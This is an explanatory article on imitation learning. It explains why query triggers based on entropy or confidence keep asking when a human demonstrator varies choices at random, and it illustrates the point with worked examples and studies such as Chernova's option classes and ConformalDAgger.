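# When an imitation learner mistakes a person's random or varied choices for its own ignorance

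## What does it mean to mistake a person's randomness for ignorance?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system (the imitator) learns to act by copying someone who already knows how (the demonstrator). The demonstrator might drive a car, guide a robot arm by remote control or answer clients' emails. Each follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The imitator fits its policy to a record of what the demonstrator did and when.

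Some imitators train once and then act alone. Others can still query the demonstrator, which means asking them to choose the action, and learn from the answer. A trigger determines when the imitator queries. It combines a measured quantity, often the imitator's uncertainty about the next action, with a threshold or probability that turns the measurement into a decision to ask.

This arrangement can fail when the demonstrator's own behaviour varies. Suppose a person passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, with no preference. The imitator cannot predict which side the person will choose next, and many triggers respond to that unpredictability the same way they respond to a gap in the imitator's knowledge. The imitator queries, receives another "left" or "right", predicts the following pass no better than before, and queries again.

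### Why an imitator asks, and why it cannot always ask

An imitator that learns from a fixed record tends to drift. A small error takes it into a situation slightly unlike any that the demonstrator produced, where it is less accurate, and its next error takes it further away. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) recounts a standard bound, by which an imitator that errs at a rate ε per action in the demonstrator's situations may err at up to T²ε in the situations it creates itself, where T is the number of steps in an episode. DAgger, a family of methods from 2011, counters the drift by letting the learner act and collecting the expert's actions in the situations it reaches. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that labelling every one of those situations takes substantial expert effort. Researchers have therefore built robots that choose when to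 ask.

A toy example from Cohen and colleagues illustrates both pressures. The demonstrator handles client relations for an expensive travel agency. When a client wants a restaurant for the evening, she sends a colleague four yes-or-no answers about whether it should offer many vegetarian dishes, have a Michelin star, serve unfamiliar local specialities, and be photogenic. Clients like variety, so she varies her answers from night to night, and she could not write down the probabilities behind them. An imitator that handles most requests frees her time, but a client quits once the recommendations clearly come from the wrong probabilities, and the agency cannot restart the relationship. The imitator therefore has to ask her seldom enough to save her time but often enough to keep clients.

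For robots the stakes can be physical. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, argue that a robot should ask for help, or for more demonstrations, where its training data poorly support the situation it is in, above all where failure is costly. (A vision-language-action policy controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction.)

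### Where apparent randomness comes from

Often the person has several equally good options, such as passing the obstacle on either side. Researchers call behaviour multimodal when it has several separate favoured actions in one situation. The travel agent, by contrast, is supposed to vary the recommendations, so an imitator that always recommended the single most likely kind of restaurant would do the job badly. People also make slips. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists missed grasps and noisy movements among the ways remote operators of a robot arm differ.

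When several people give demonstrations, the data also includes the differences between them. In the same study, behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to recorded situations and actions, put a square nut on a rod in 79% of attempts after 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator. After 300 demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill, it succeeded in 53%. Mandlekar and colleagues think suboptimal and multimodal data most likely explain the drop. Two of the six operators were inexperienced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of varied demonstrations from the effect of poor ones.

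A person's choice can also have a reason that the learner cannot observe. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, placed a block outside a robot's initial field of view and had operators pick it up with whichever robot hand was nearer. Operators standing in the room could see the block and always chose the correct hand, but the robot's cameras recorded nothing that explained the choice. A policy trained on those demonstrations picked the correct hand in 50% of 30 trials, the same as chance. When operators instead made the robot lean over and look before choosing, the trained policy picked correctly in all 30. Restricting operators to the robot's view was not enough if they already knew where the block was. The policy trained on their demonstrations was right 53% of the time.

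The missing cue can be subtler than a block out of sight. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, point out that demonstrations can be consistent for the operator and still look inconsistent to a policy that lacks the operator's cues. In their study, novices gave demonstrations while seeing the robot hand drawn as a few points, with the thumb and index finger emphasised. A policy trained on these demonstrations put a mug in a box in 46.3% of episodes when it observed the scene as a dense cloud of points, and in 57.3% when it observed the hand and object points. The two policies also processed their inputs differently, so the shared cue may not account for the whole gain. People also act on what they did a moment ago, so memory can be another hidden cause. A person who strictly alternates between left and right is predictable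 to a learner that has a record of the last pass, but looks random to one that doesn't.

Finally, recording errors can add variation to the data. A timestamp that is off by a few frames pairs an action with the wrong situation, and a badly calibrated joint sensor gives different readings for the same posture. Robotics teams know that all these kinds of variation are harmful. *TacMind* (2026), a project on touch in robot manipulation, advises operators to avoid arbitrary variation between similar situations when collecting data. Following this advice can remove free choices, but it doesn't help when an operator is already consistent and acts for reasons the cameras don't capture.

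### Random relative to what the learner observes

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, so that more data can remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the demonstrator's behaviour as the learner sees it, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer a probability of 1/2, as for the coin, but a dictionary settles the question about the word.

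The phrase "as the learner sees it" matters because whether a choice is random depends on what the learner can observe. Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, note that the roll of a die is no longer random for anyone who has measured all the relevant physical quantities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes of data overlap but separate cleanly once the learner receives a second feature. They conclude that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute, because each depends on the inputs and the set of candidate models. The same is true of the hidden block. As long as the robot's images omit the block, the operator's choice of hand is aleatoric for the robot, however many more demonstrations of the same sort it receives. A query supplies one more action in the situation as the imitator perceives it, so a trigger should depend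 on whether another answer of that kind would help, not on whether the person "really" chose at random.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable the next action is. For a policy that gives action *a* the probability p(a),

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

If a person always goes left, their choices have an entropy of 0 bits. An even choice between two sides has 1 bit, an even choice among four has 2, and a 90–10 preference has about 0.47. If the travel agent answers yes to each of her four questions with probability 1/3, her entropy is about 3.7 bits per recommendation, and it is the same on the thousandth evening as on the first.

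The imitator does not know the demonstrator's policy. In the Bayesian treatment it has a set of candidate policies, gives each a probability in the light of the data, and predicts the next action by averaging the candidates with those weights. The entropy of this averaged prediction splits exactly:

total entropy = expected entropy under each candidate policy + information gain.

The expected entropy, which is the aleatoric part, is the average over the candidates of how unpredictable the next action would be if that candidate were the true policy. The remainder is the information gain, or mutual information, which is how much seeing one more action is expected to reduce uncertainty about which policy is right. It is large when the candidates make confident predictions that conflict, and zero when they all give the same probabilities, however evenly those probabilities are spread.

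The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces the identity to work by Ash in 1965. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) made it a practical criterion for choosing questions, in which the learner asks where total entropy minus expected entropy is greatest. The aim of reducing uncertainty about the model as fast as possible was already decades old, but pursuing it directly meant updating the model for every possible answer to every possible question. Because mutual information is symmetric, Houlsby and colleagues could compute the same number from the entropies of the answers alone. They also warned that a learner that uses total entropy without subtracting expected entropy keeps querying regions where the answers are noisy, even if it already knows how noisy they are.

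For actions that are numbers, such as a steering angle, there is a parallel split by variance, which Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set beside the entropy version. It is the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within each candidate policy + variance between the candidates' mean actions.

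The within-candidate term is the aleatoric part and the between-candidate term is the epistemic part. Variance is a coarser measure than entropy because, as Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) stress in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, two candidates can share a mean and a variance and still favour quite different actions. Suppose one candidate swerves 1 metre to the left or right with equal probability. The other drives straight on half the time and otherwise swerves 1.41 metres to the left or right with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (up to rounding), so the epistemic variance is zero. Yet a single observed action reveals which candidate is right, which provides one bit of information if the two were equally likely beforehand.

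### Two obstacles

A simple example shows what the entropy split adds. An imitator has watched a person pass a familiar obstacle 1,000 times, 500 times on the left and 500 on the right. At a new obstacle, it assigns equal probability to two rules, "always left" and "always right". At both obstacles it predicts "left" with probability 1/2, so the entropy is 1 bit.

| Situation | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy under each candidate (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
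|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar obstacle, before any pass | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Familiar obstacle, after 5 left and 5 right | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Familiar obstacle, after 50 left and 50 right | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Familiar obstacle, after 500 left and 500 right | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |
| New obstacle, "always left" or "always right" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rows for the familiar obstacle assume that the passes are independent and that the imitator initially considered every probability of going left equally plausible. The total entropy is the same in every row. At the familiar obstacle, the next action after 1,000 passes provides only about 1/1,400 of a bit of information about which candidate is right, because every candidate that still fits the data puts the chance of "left" close to one half. At the new obstacle, the person would be perfectly predictable under either rule, so one action shows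 which rule they follow and the entropy falls to zero. Splitting the variance gives the same picture in this case. If left is −1 and right is +1, the total variance is 1 at both obstacles. Almost all of it is within the candidates at the familiar obstacle, and all of it is between them at the new one.

Guilhoto and colleagues prove a general version of the pattern in the first four rows. If the model can represent the true behaviour and its parameters converge to the right values, the information gain tends to zero as data accumulate, leaving only the entropy of the demonstrator's own choices.

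It is unclear whether an imitator can separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice, though the arithmetic makes it look simple. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, find incoherencies in the measures of both and question whether the two should add up to total uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that with finite data the information gain only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited further data would remove, and that the estimate can be far off. In their simple test models, the information gain came closer to what the learner would gain from the next observation, which is the quantity a trigger needs.

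### Two ways for a trigger to be wrong

A trigger can make the imitator keep asking indefinitely in situations where it has nothing left to learn, a failure seen in early work on robots that ask for help. It can also fail to prompt a question when there is something to learn, so the imitator acts on a guess. Needless questions take up the person's time, and a missed question can lead to a crash. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) illustrates both errors in a driving simulator. An uncertainty estimate gave no warning of a safety violation at one step, and at another it triggered a request for help while the agent was driving correctly. The paper uses this example to motivate a rival method, so it shows that both errors occur but not how often.

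A single threshold on entropy can produce both errors at once. Suppose that at a third obstacle the imitator gives "always left" a probability of 90% and "always right" 10%. The entropy is 0.47 bits, all of it information gain. With a threshold of 0.7 bits, the imitator queries at the familiar obstacle on every pass but never at the third, where it has a one in ten chance of choosing a side the person never uses. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 bits makes it query at the third obstacle too, but doesn't stop the questions at the familiar one. Raising it above 1 bit stops the questions at all three. A threshold of 0.1 bits on information gain would instead make the imitator query at the new obstacle and the third, and stop querying at the familiar one within about ten evenly split passes.

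## Why does an entropy or confidence trigger never stop asking?

Suppose an imitator chooses between two actions and queries whenever the entropy of its prediction exceeds 0.5 bits, which happens when the less likely action has a probability above about 11%. If the demonstrator takes the rarer action more often than that in some situation, an imitator that has learned the right probabilities will query every time it visits that situation. Many triggers use confidence, the probability of the most likely action, instead of entropy. With two actions, the equivalent rule is to query whenever confidence falls below about 89%.

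Under this rule, the imitator asks a consistent demonstrator few questions. Suppose it initially considers every probability of going left equally plausible. If the person always goes left, the predicted chance of "right" after n passes is 1/(n + 2), and the entropy drops below 0.5 bits after eight passes. If the person picks a side at random, the entropy settles near 1 bit and the questions continue, unless the first few answers happen to agree. Queries then grow linearly with time. If such a choice comes up once in 20 decisions, the imitator makes 500 queries in 10,000 decisions and 5,000 in 100,000.

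These queries gradually outnumber the useful ones. Suppose a job has 20 equally common situations, and the demonstrator is perfectly consistent in 19 of them. The learner makes eight queries in each of those 19, or 152 in all. The remaining situation, where the demonstrator chooses freely, accounts for 77% of all queries after 10,000 decisions and 97% after 100,000.

Early luck can also make the imitator stop asking too soon. A person who goes left 80% of the time has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the imitator should query at every pass. But there is a 17% chance that the first eight answers are all "left". The imitator then estimates the probability of the other action at 10% instead of 20% and stops asking. It gets no more answers there, so it doesn't discover the mistake.

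### Confidence-Based Autonomy

Chernova (2009) gave an early and unusually plain account of the problem in *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration*, describing it as a flaw in her own method. Confidence-Based Autonomy uses a classifier, a program that picks one of a fixed set of actions for each situation and reports its confidence. The robot acts alone only if the situation is close to one the demonstrator has already covered and the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it stops and asks the demonstrator to choose an action. Sony's humanoid robot QRIO asked by opening its arms and saying "What should I do now?" The demonstrator can also correct a wrong action afterwards, which adds another example to the training data.

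Earlier methods used a single confidence threshold set by hand. Chernova's algorithm calculates one for each boundary between actions. It trains the classifier on part of the demonstrations, tests it on the rest, and sets the threshold to the average confidence of the points the classifier gets wrong. If there are no errors, the threshold is zero and the robot can generalise freely. Where demonstrations of two actions overlap, errors persist, so the threshold stays above zero and the classifier's confidence stays below it in much of the overlap. Chernova intended this, because she expected further demonstrations to settle which action was right.

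The method worked when the demonstrator was consistent. A four-legged robot learned to walk through a maze from 53 demonstrations over five laps and then requested no more. In a driving simulator, the full method needed 703 demonstrations to drive without collisions, while a version that relied only on corrections needed 547. Chernova attributes the difference to queries that raised the classifier's confidence without changing what the car did. But the queries also reduced collisions during training from 278 to 188.

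Confidence-Based Autonomy assumes that each situation has a single best action and that the demonstrator shows it consistently. Both assumptions fail when an obstacle stands in the robot's path with free space on either side. They can also fail over timing, since a person can start to turn anywhere between a metre and half a metre from the obstacle and still avoid it. Nearly identical situations then carry different labels. Chernova writes that in such a region the algorithm would collect "an infinite number of overlapping demonstration points", because more data cannot help the classifier.

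In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2014) also argue that free choices leave a persistent region of low confidence, which leads to repeated requests. They describe a 1996 forerunner, Clouse's "Ask For Help" framework, in which an agent requests advice when it rates all the available actions about equally. An agent that has correctly learned that the actions are equally good would therefore ask too.

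### Option classes

Chernova's remedy was to let the classifier learn "left or right" as a category of its own, which she called an option class. The algorithm runs every time the classifier gets new data:

1. It trains the classifier on all the demonstrations and collects the points that fall below the confidence threshold.
2. It calculates the average distance from each demonstration to its nearest neighbour and multiplies this by 1.5.
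3. It links low-confidence points that lie closer together than that distance, which produces clusters.
4. If a cluster is large enough and contains at least two different actions, it temporarily relabels the whole cluster as a choice between those actions.
5. It retrains the classifier with the new labels. When the robot later reaches a situation in the option class, it draws one of the actions at random, in proportion to how often each occurs in the cluster.
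6. It restores the original labels, so that an option class that arose from too little data can dissolve at the next update.

The algorithm also does not count it as an error when the demonstrated action is "left" and the classifier predicts "left or right", which keeps the new category from creating more uncertainty.

Chernova tested the idea on the QRIO robot with a coloured post in its way. The robot could step forward, left or right, and a noisy vision system estimated its position relative to the post. She recorded 50 complete trials, choosing at random wherever several actions were valid, and then ran each version of the algorithm 20 times on the recordings in random order. A policy counted as complete if the classifier was confident everywhere, so that the robot would never need to ask.

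| | Without option classes | With option classes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with a complete policy | 20% | 90% |
| Demonstrations used | 100 ± 41 | 67 ± 12 |
| of which the robot requested | 96 ± 42 | 56 ± 11 |
| of which were corrections | 4 ± 3 | 11 ± 5 |
| Demonstrations in the regions of free choice | 43 ± 19 | 15 ± 6 |

Of the 33 demonstrations saved, 28 were in regions of free choice, which is good evidence that free choices caused most of the waste. The table probably understates that waste, because the recordings ended after 50 trials, whereas a robot with an incomplete policy would have gone on asking. All 20 runs reshuffled the same trials of one task, so they provide little evidence of how often free choices cause trouble elsewhere. Corrections also rose from 4 to 11, which offset part of the saving in requests.

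The resulting policies also differed in which choices they treated as free. One had four option classes, including a small region where all three actions were acceptable. In another, the classifier happened to find a clean boundary through the middle region, so the policy was slightly biased towards passing on the right. All of the policies got the real robot past the post.

The weakness is in step 4, where the algorithm treats even a few conflicting labels as proof that every action in the cluster is valid. Chernova set the minimum cluster size to three points, although her pseudocode requires more than three. If three people go left and one person's hand slips to the right, the robot could therefore learn that "right" is acceptable and go right on about a quarter of its visits. Each correction adds another "left" to the cluster and makes the mistake rarer, but the robot can still go right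 until there are enough "lefts" for the option class to disappear.

Chernova knew that free choices, sensor noise and human error look identical to the robot. She assumed that all the demonstrated actions were valid because this let people demonstrate naturally, one action at a time, which took less effort than listing every valid action. The assumption suits an open space with one post in it. It would work badly for the Maniformer team's hidden block, where the operator's choice of hand looked random to the robot but only one hand was correct each time. An option class would stop the robot's questions there, but the robot would choose the wrong hand about half the time.

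### Why a higher threshold doesn't help

Raising the entropy threshold can stop the useful questions before the pointless ones, because a new situation can have lower entropy than a familiar free choice, as with the obstacle where the imitator was 90% sure of "always left". At a threshold of 0.9 bits, the imitator still queries forever wherever the demonstrator chooses between two actions and takes the rarer one more than about 32% of the time. A threshold above 1 bit ends the queries at two-action choices, but the imitator can still query at a free choice among four actions.

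That example favors entropy triggers because it assumes an imitator that averages over several candidate policies, whereas most trained networks amount to a single candidate. At a new obstacle, one network may always go left and another always right, purely because of differences in training. Each has an entropy of zero there and 1 bit at the familiar obstacle, so any threshold that makes it query at the new obstacle also makes it query at the familiar one.

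Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, prove a general version of this. If two inputs have the same total entropy under a group of networks, but one has more epistemic uncertainty, at least one network in the group must give that input the lower entropy. Total entropy is the sum of the information gain, which measures epistemic uncertainty, and the average entropy of the individual networks, so when the total is the same, more information gain means a lower average. Nobody can tell in advance whether the network they have trained is one that ranks the inputs wrongly.

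A classifier can also be confident far from its training data. Chernova gives the example of demonstrations that form a ring around an empty region. Many classifiers are most confident in the middle of the ring, so her method has a separate test for distance.

Mukhoti and colleagues built a dataset, Dirty-MNIST, to expose the problem in image recognition. It mixes ordinary handwritten digits with ambiguous ones, such as a shape that could be a 4 or a 9. They trained three kinds of network on it, then showed them pictures of clothing, which none had seen in training. They used AUROC to measure how well the entropy of a network's output separated clothing from digits. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of clothing has higher entropy than a randomly chosen digit, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The three networks scored between 83% and 84%.

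This score would presumably have been lower without the clean digits, which are easy to tell from clothing because their entropy is low. The entropies of clothing and ambiguous digits overlapped heavily. A measure of how close an image lay to the training data in the network's internal representation scored 99.9% with one network, but only 71% and 89% with the other two.

More data did not reduce the entropy. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST, the average entropy on test images was 0.74, 0.66 and 0.83. The information gain, which they estimated from five networks, fell from 0.048 to 0.029.

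They also ran an experiment that resembles an imitator choosing its queries. A network started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly requested labels for the five images it was most uncertain about, from a pool of 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. When it chose by entropy, its accuracy peaked at 50%. When it chose by distance from the training data, it reached 70% with 240 labels. With only clean digits in the pool, choosing by entropy still reached 90%, although it took 245 labels instead of 160, so the problem is easy to miss on clean data. The mixed pool was an extreme case, and few demonstrators are that inconsistent.

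A more recent robotics experiment also found that entropy is a weak sign of missing knowledge. Keller and colleagues tested simulated robots that handed their most uncertain tasks to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human helper. They scored each uncertainty measure on a scale where 0 matched choosing tasks at random and 1 matched choosing them with perfect hindsight. The entropy of the robot's planned actions scored 0.29. Two measures of unpredictability in the policy's language component scored −0.06 and −0.13, no better than random, while measures of distance from the training data scored about 0.5. The experiment did not vary how random the demonstrators were, so it does not show that free choices are the reason entropy is a weak sign.

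Keller and colleagues also explain why entropy can look like a better trigger than it is. Many evaluations let a system pass on the cases it is uncertain about and count its errors only on the rest. Passing on a coin toss improves that score, even though nobody could have predicted the toss. If the evaluation instead measures how much better the helper does than the system on the passed cases, passing on a coin toss gains nothing, because the helper can't predict it either.

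### Intervals that adapt to the demonstrator

A fixed measure of uncertainty ignores how surprising the demonstrator's recent answers have been. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, use those answers to adjust the measure as the robot works. Their method, ConformalDAgger, places an interval around the robot's predicted action and queries when the interval becomes too wide. Each time the demonstrator acts, it updates the interval:

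q ← q + (γ/p)(err − α).

Here q is the distance from the prediction to the edge of the interval (the method tracks each side separately), and err is 1 if the demonstrator's action fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). The designer chooses the step size γ and the acceptable share of misses α. The probability of receiving an answer at that moment is p. With α at 10%, a miss widens the interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it, for the same γ and p. In the long run, the share of misses approaches α, whatever process generates the actions.

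Zhao and colleagues designed the method for demonstrators who change their minds. In one simulation, the demonstrator began placing a cup at a new goal after several episodes. In the first episode with the new goal, the share of time the demonstrator spent intervening rose from about 20% to about 60%. The figure was about 30% for a method based on disagreement within an ensemble. The extra interventions let the robot learn the new goal sooner. Wider intervals are the right response here because once the robot has learned the change, its predictions improve and the intervals can narrow again.

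The long-run guarantee implies that the intervals also widen when the demonstrator is merely random. Suppose a person passes an obstacle on either side with equal probability, and the robot cannot predict which. An interval that covers only one side contains the person's action at most half the time. To contain it 90% of the time overall, the interval must span both sides and the gap between them on at least 80% of passes. If that gap is wider than the query threshold, the robot asks on most passes, and retraining on the answers does not make the next choice more predictable.

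The effect can also spread to situations where the person is consistent, because the method carries the interval from one moment to the next. After one surprising answer, it takes roughly nine unsurprising ones to return the interval to its old width, and the robot may have to ask for some of those answers. Zhao and colleagues reset the intervals at the start of each episode, which limits how long the effect can last.

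None of their experiments tested a demonstrator who chose at random between separate options. The closest evidence comes from a test in which a person remotely controlled a real robot arm to wipe a whiteboard. The person's strategy stayed the same, but noise in their hand movements raised the robot's uncertainty, though not enough to trigger a query. Short episodes can also cause the reverse problem, where the intervals are too narrow. In simulations with more frequent feedback, the intervals missed the demonstrator's actions more often than intended.

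The outcome therefore depends heavily on the threshold. The preprint *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) reports that with a threshold of 0.03, the robot asked 70–80% of the time in the first episode, before the demonstrator had changed anything. The researchers chose 0.06 because it led to some questions before the change, but not too many. With a random demonstrator, choosing the threshold this way would raise it until the questions about free choices subsided. That is risky because at 0.18 and above, the method could fail to flag high uncertainty and had to rely on the person to step in unasked.

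## What goes wrong when every hypothesis says the person is deterministic?

Chernova's option classes helped because they let the classifier represent "left or right" as an answer. Many learners can't represent this because they use a deterministic hypothesis class, in which each candidate policy assigns exactly one action to each situation. They learn by working out which candidate is correct, but no candidate is correct if the person varies their action in the same situation.

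Separating the person's randomness from the learner's own ignorance doesn't help when every candidate model of the person is deterministic. Each candidate gives a single next action probability 1, so the expected entropy under the candidates is zero. The learner is right to subtract this expected entropy from the total entropy, but subtracting zero leaves all of the total to count as information gain. This happens however random the demonstrator is, because it follows from the choice of candidates.

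### Strict elimination

The simplest learner of this kind discards every hypothesis that an observed action contradicts. *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) describes an algorithm from 1994 that requests a label only when at least two of the remaining hypotheses disagree about it. Suppose the hypotheses at an obstacle are "always left" and "always right". The learner asks once, gets the answer "left", discards "always right" and never asks there again. If the person actually picks a side at random, the learner is now certain, wrongly, that they always go left.

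If the learner later sees the person go right, every hypothesis has a probability of zero, so the learner has no belief to act on. The 1994 rule also gives it no reason to ask, because there are no hypotheses left to disagree.

With two actions, only an action the learner did not request can rule out every remaining hypothesis. The learner asks when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so whichever answer it gets, at least one of them predicted it. A learner that sees only the answers to its own questions therefore never finds out that all its hypotheses are wrong.

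A learner that assumes a person is deterministic can rule out the truth after a single slip. Suppose a person always starts to turn at the same distance from an obstacle, somewhere within a 1-metre range, and the learner asks at chosen distances whether to turn yet. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to about a millimetre. But if each answer has a 10% chance of being a slip, there is a 65% chance of at least one slip in ten answers, and the first slip makes the learner discard the half of the range that contains the true distance. Every later answer is consistent with some distance in the remaining range, so the learner gets no sign of the error.

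Cohen and colleagues note that randomness in the demonstrator makes this style of learning impossible. An action can rule out a candidate only if the candidate gave it a probability of zero. In their travel agency example, one evening without a Michelin star rules out the candidate in which the client always wants one. But no answer can rule out "yes one time in three" or "yes two times in three", because each answer only doubles the odds of one against the other.

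A larger deterministic class can produce the opposite error. Suppose each candidate is a complete list of future choices, such as "left, right, right, left, ...", and the learner starts with all possible lists equally likely. One of the lists will match whatever the person does, but their average prediction gives "left" a probability of 1/2 on every pass, as a fair coin would. Each answer eliminates half of the remaining lists, a gain of one bit of information, yet leaves the next choice as unpredictable as before. A trigger based on information gain would make this learner ask forever.

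### Allowing for slips

An obvious fix is for each hypothesis to allow for mistakes, so that no action can eliminate it. Suppose the learner starts with two equally likely rules: the person goes left but slips 10% of the time, or goes right but slips 10% of the time. Going left has a probability of 0.9 under the first rule and 0.1 under the second, so each "left" the learner sees multiplies the odds in favour of the first rule by 9, and each "right" divides them by 9.

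If the learner keeps querying while its belief in the left rule is between 5% and 95%, it stops when either answer is two ahead, because a one-answer lead for "left" brings the belief to 90% and a two-answer lead brings it to 98.8%. If the person chooses each side with equal probability, the lead follows a random walk, moving one step up or down with each answer. The learner then stops after four queries on average, about 99% sure of a rule that the person does not follow. Half the time, the first two answers agree and it stops after only two queries.

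The confidence would be justified if one of the rules were true. If the person went left except for 10% slips, the learner would stop after 2.4 queries on average and pick the correct rule 98.8% of the time. Splitting the entropy doesn't reveal the error either, because a threshold of 0.1 bits on the information gain from the next answer would lead to the same queries. That gain is 0.53 bits when the learner thinks both rules equally likely, 0.21 bits when it is 90% sure of one, and 0.03 bits when it is 98.8% sure.

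If the learner assumes the person slips more often, the error appears later. The table shows the effect of different assumed slip rates when the person actually chooses each side equally often.

| Assumed slip rate | Each action changes the odds by a factor of | Lead needed to stop | Average number of queries | Belief on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 1 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 9 | 2 | 4 | 98.8% |
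| 20% | 4 | 3 | 9 | 98.5% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4 | 16 | 96.7% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 8 | 64 | 96.2% |

The average number of queries is the square of the lead, and the learner always ends up confident in a false rule. At a slip rate of 50%, both rules predict a fair coin flip. No answer can then shift the learner's belief from 50%, so it asks forever, even though the two rules make identical predictions.

With enough data, the learner could detect the problem. The left rule predicts about two "rights" in 20 passes. If the person went right ten times, the learner could calculate that the rule would produce ten or more slips in only about one of every 140,000 sets of 20 passes. But updating the odds compares the two rules only with each other, so it cannot show that both fit badly. The learner would need to run a separate check like this calculation, and after two or four answers it would have too little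 data to do so.

If the person keeps working alongside the learner, so that it sees a new choice after every decision whether or not it asked, the walk no longer ends when the learner becomes confident. A symmetric random walk returns to its starting point infinitely often, and each return brings the learner's belief back to between 5% and 95%, so it asks again. The queries become rarer but never stop for good. On average, the learner makes about 74 in its first 1,000 decisions, 237 in its first 10,000 and 755 in its first 100,000.

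For most of that time, the learner is far too confident. After 1,000 choices between two equally likely options, one side leads by about 25 on average, and a lead of 25 gives that side's rule odds of roughly 10²⁴ to 1. When the lead eventually changes sides, the learner becomes just as certain of the other rule. With these two hypotheses, the learner is therefore falsely confident on most passes and keeps asking questions indefinitely on the rest.

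The learner keeps asking forever only if the person chooses left and right equally often. If the person goes left 60% of the time, the walk drifts towards "left", and the learner asks only about 13 questions, however long it watches. It ends up certain of the "left" rule, which mispredicts about 40% of the person's choices instead of 10%. If this learner sees only the answers it requests, it has a 31% chance of settling on the "right" rule, the opposite of the person's preference. Few preferences are perfectly balanced, so a small class of deterministic hypotheses probably leads to false confidence more often than to endless questions.

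### What the assumption bought

Theorists had good reasons to assume a consistent demonstrator. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (2010), Syed and Schapire proved that an imitator can earn nearly as much reward as an expert if it predicts the expert's actions accurately enough. They assume that the imitator is deterministic and that, at every time step, its action differs from the expert's with probability at most ε. They state that they do not assume the expert is deterministic.

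For small ε, this is close to assuming a deterministic expert, and Cohen and colleagues call it only slightly weaker. One of Syed and Schapire's own lemmas implies that if ε is 1%, the expert must take the imitator's action at least 90% of the time in at least 90% of the situations the expert reaches at any given step. If the expert chose every action by tossing a coin, any deterministic imitator would have an ε of at least 1/2.

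In return, they get two guarantees. For an episode of H steps with a reward of at most R per step and an error rate of ε, the imitator falls short of any expert by at most 2√ε·H²R. If the expert's own policy is Δ below the best possible, the shortfall is also at most 4εH³R + Δ. Halving the first bound requires cutting the error rate to a quarter, while halving the error rate is enough to halve the part of the second bound that depends on it, so a good expert needs to give far fewer demonstrations.

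Syed and Schapire explain the second guarantee with the example of an optimal expert who picks at random between two actions in every situation. Both actions must be optimal, so an imitator that always takes one of them is also optimal, even though it mispredicts the expert at least half the time. False confidence in "always left" may therefore do no harm if the aim is to get past the obstacle, but it would do harm at the travel agency, where variety is part of the job.

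The formal guarantees do not cover the free choices that motivate them. In an episode of 100 steps, both bounds exceed the total available reward unless the imitator's error rate, ε, is below 1 in 40,000. If one decision in 20 is an even choice between two sides, a deterministic imitator mispredicts at least 2.5% of actions, a thousand times that limit. The imitator may still do well, since these are worst-case bounds, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

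Judah and colleagues assumed a deterministic expert outright, and used the assumption to reduce the number of questions. Their learner has a simulator in which it can try out its current policy, and it asks the expert for an action only in selected situations. In an episode of T steps with a reward between 0 and 1 per step, they count how many answers the learner needs to come within ε of the expert's total reward (here ε is a shortfall in reward). The two counts, leaving out constant factors and the chance of failure, are:

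- T³/ε for a learner that passively watches the expert. It can afford an error rate of about ε/T², which takes about T²/ε independent examples, and each example may require the expert to act for up to T steps.
- T·log(T³/ε) for the learner that asks. It trains in T rounds, and in each round the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy it needs.

With 100 steps and an allowed shortfall of 1, the passive learner needs about 1,000,000 labels and the active one about 1,400. The logarithm arises because each answer rules out a large share of the hypotheses, as in the search for the turning distance. It also requires that the class contain the expert's policy and have limited complexity, and that the surviving hypotheses not disagree over too large a share of situations. In the worst case, the active learner could need about T times as many labels as the passive one.

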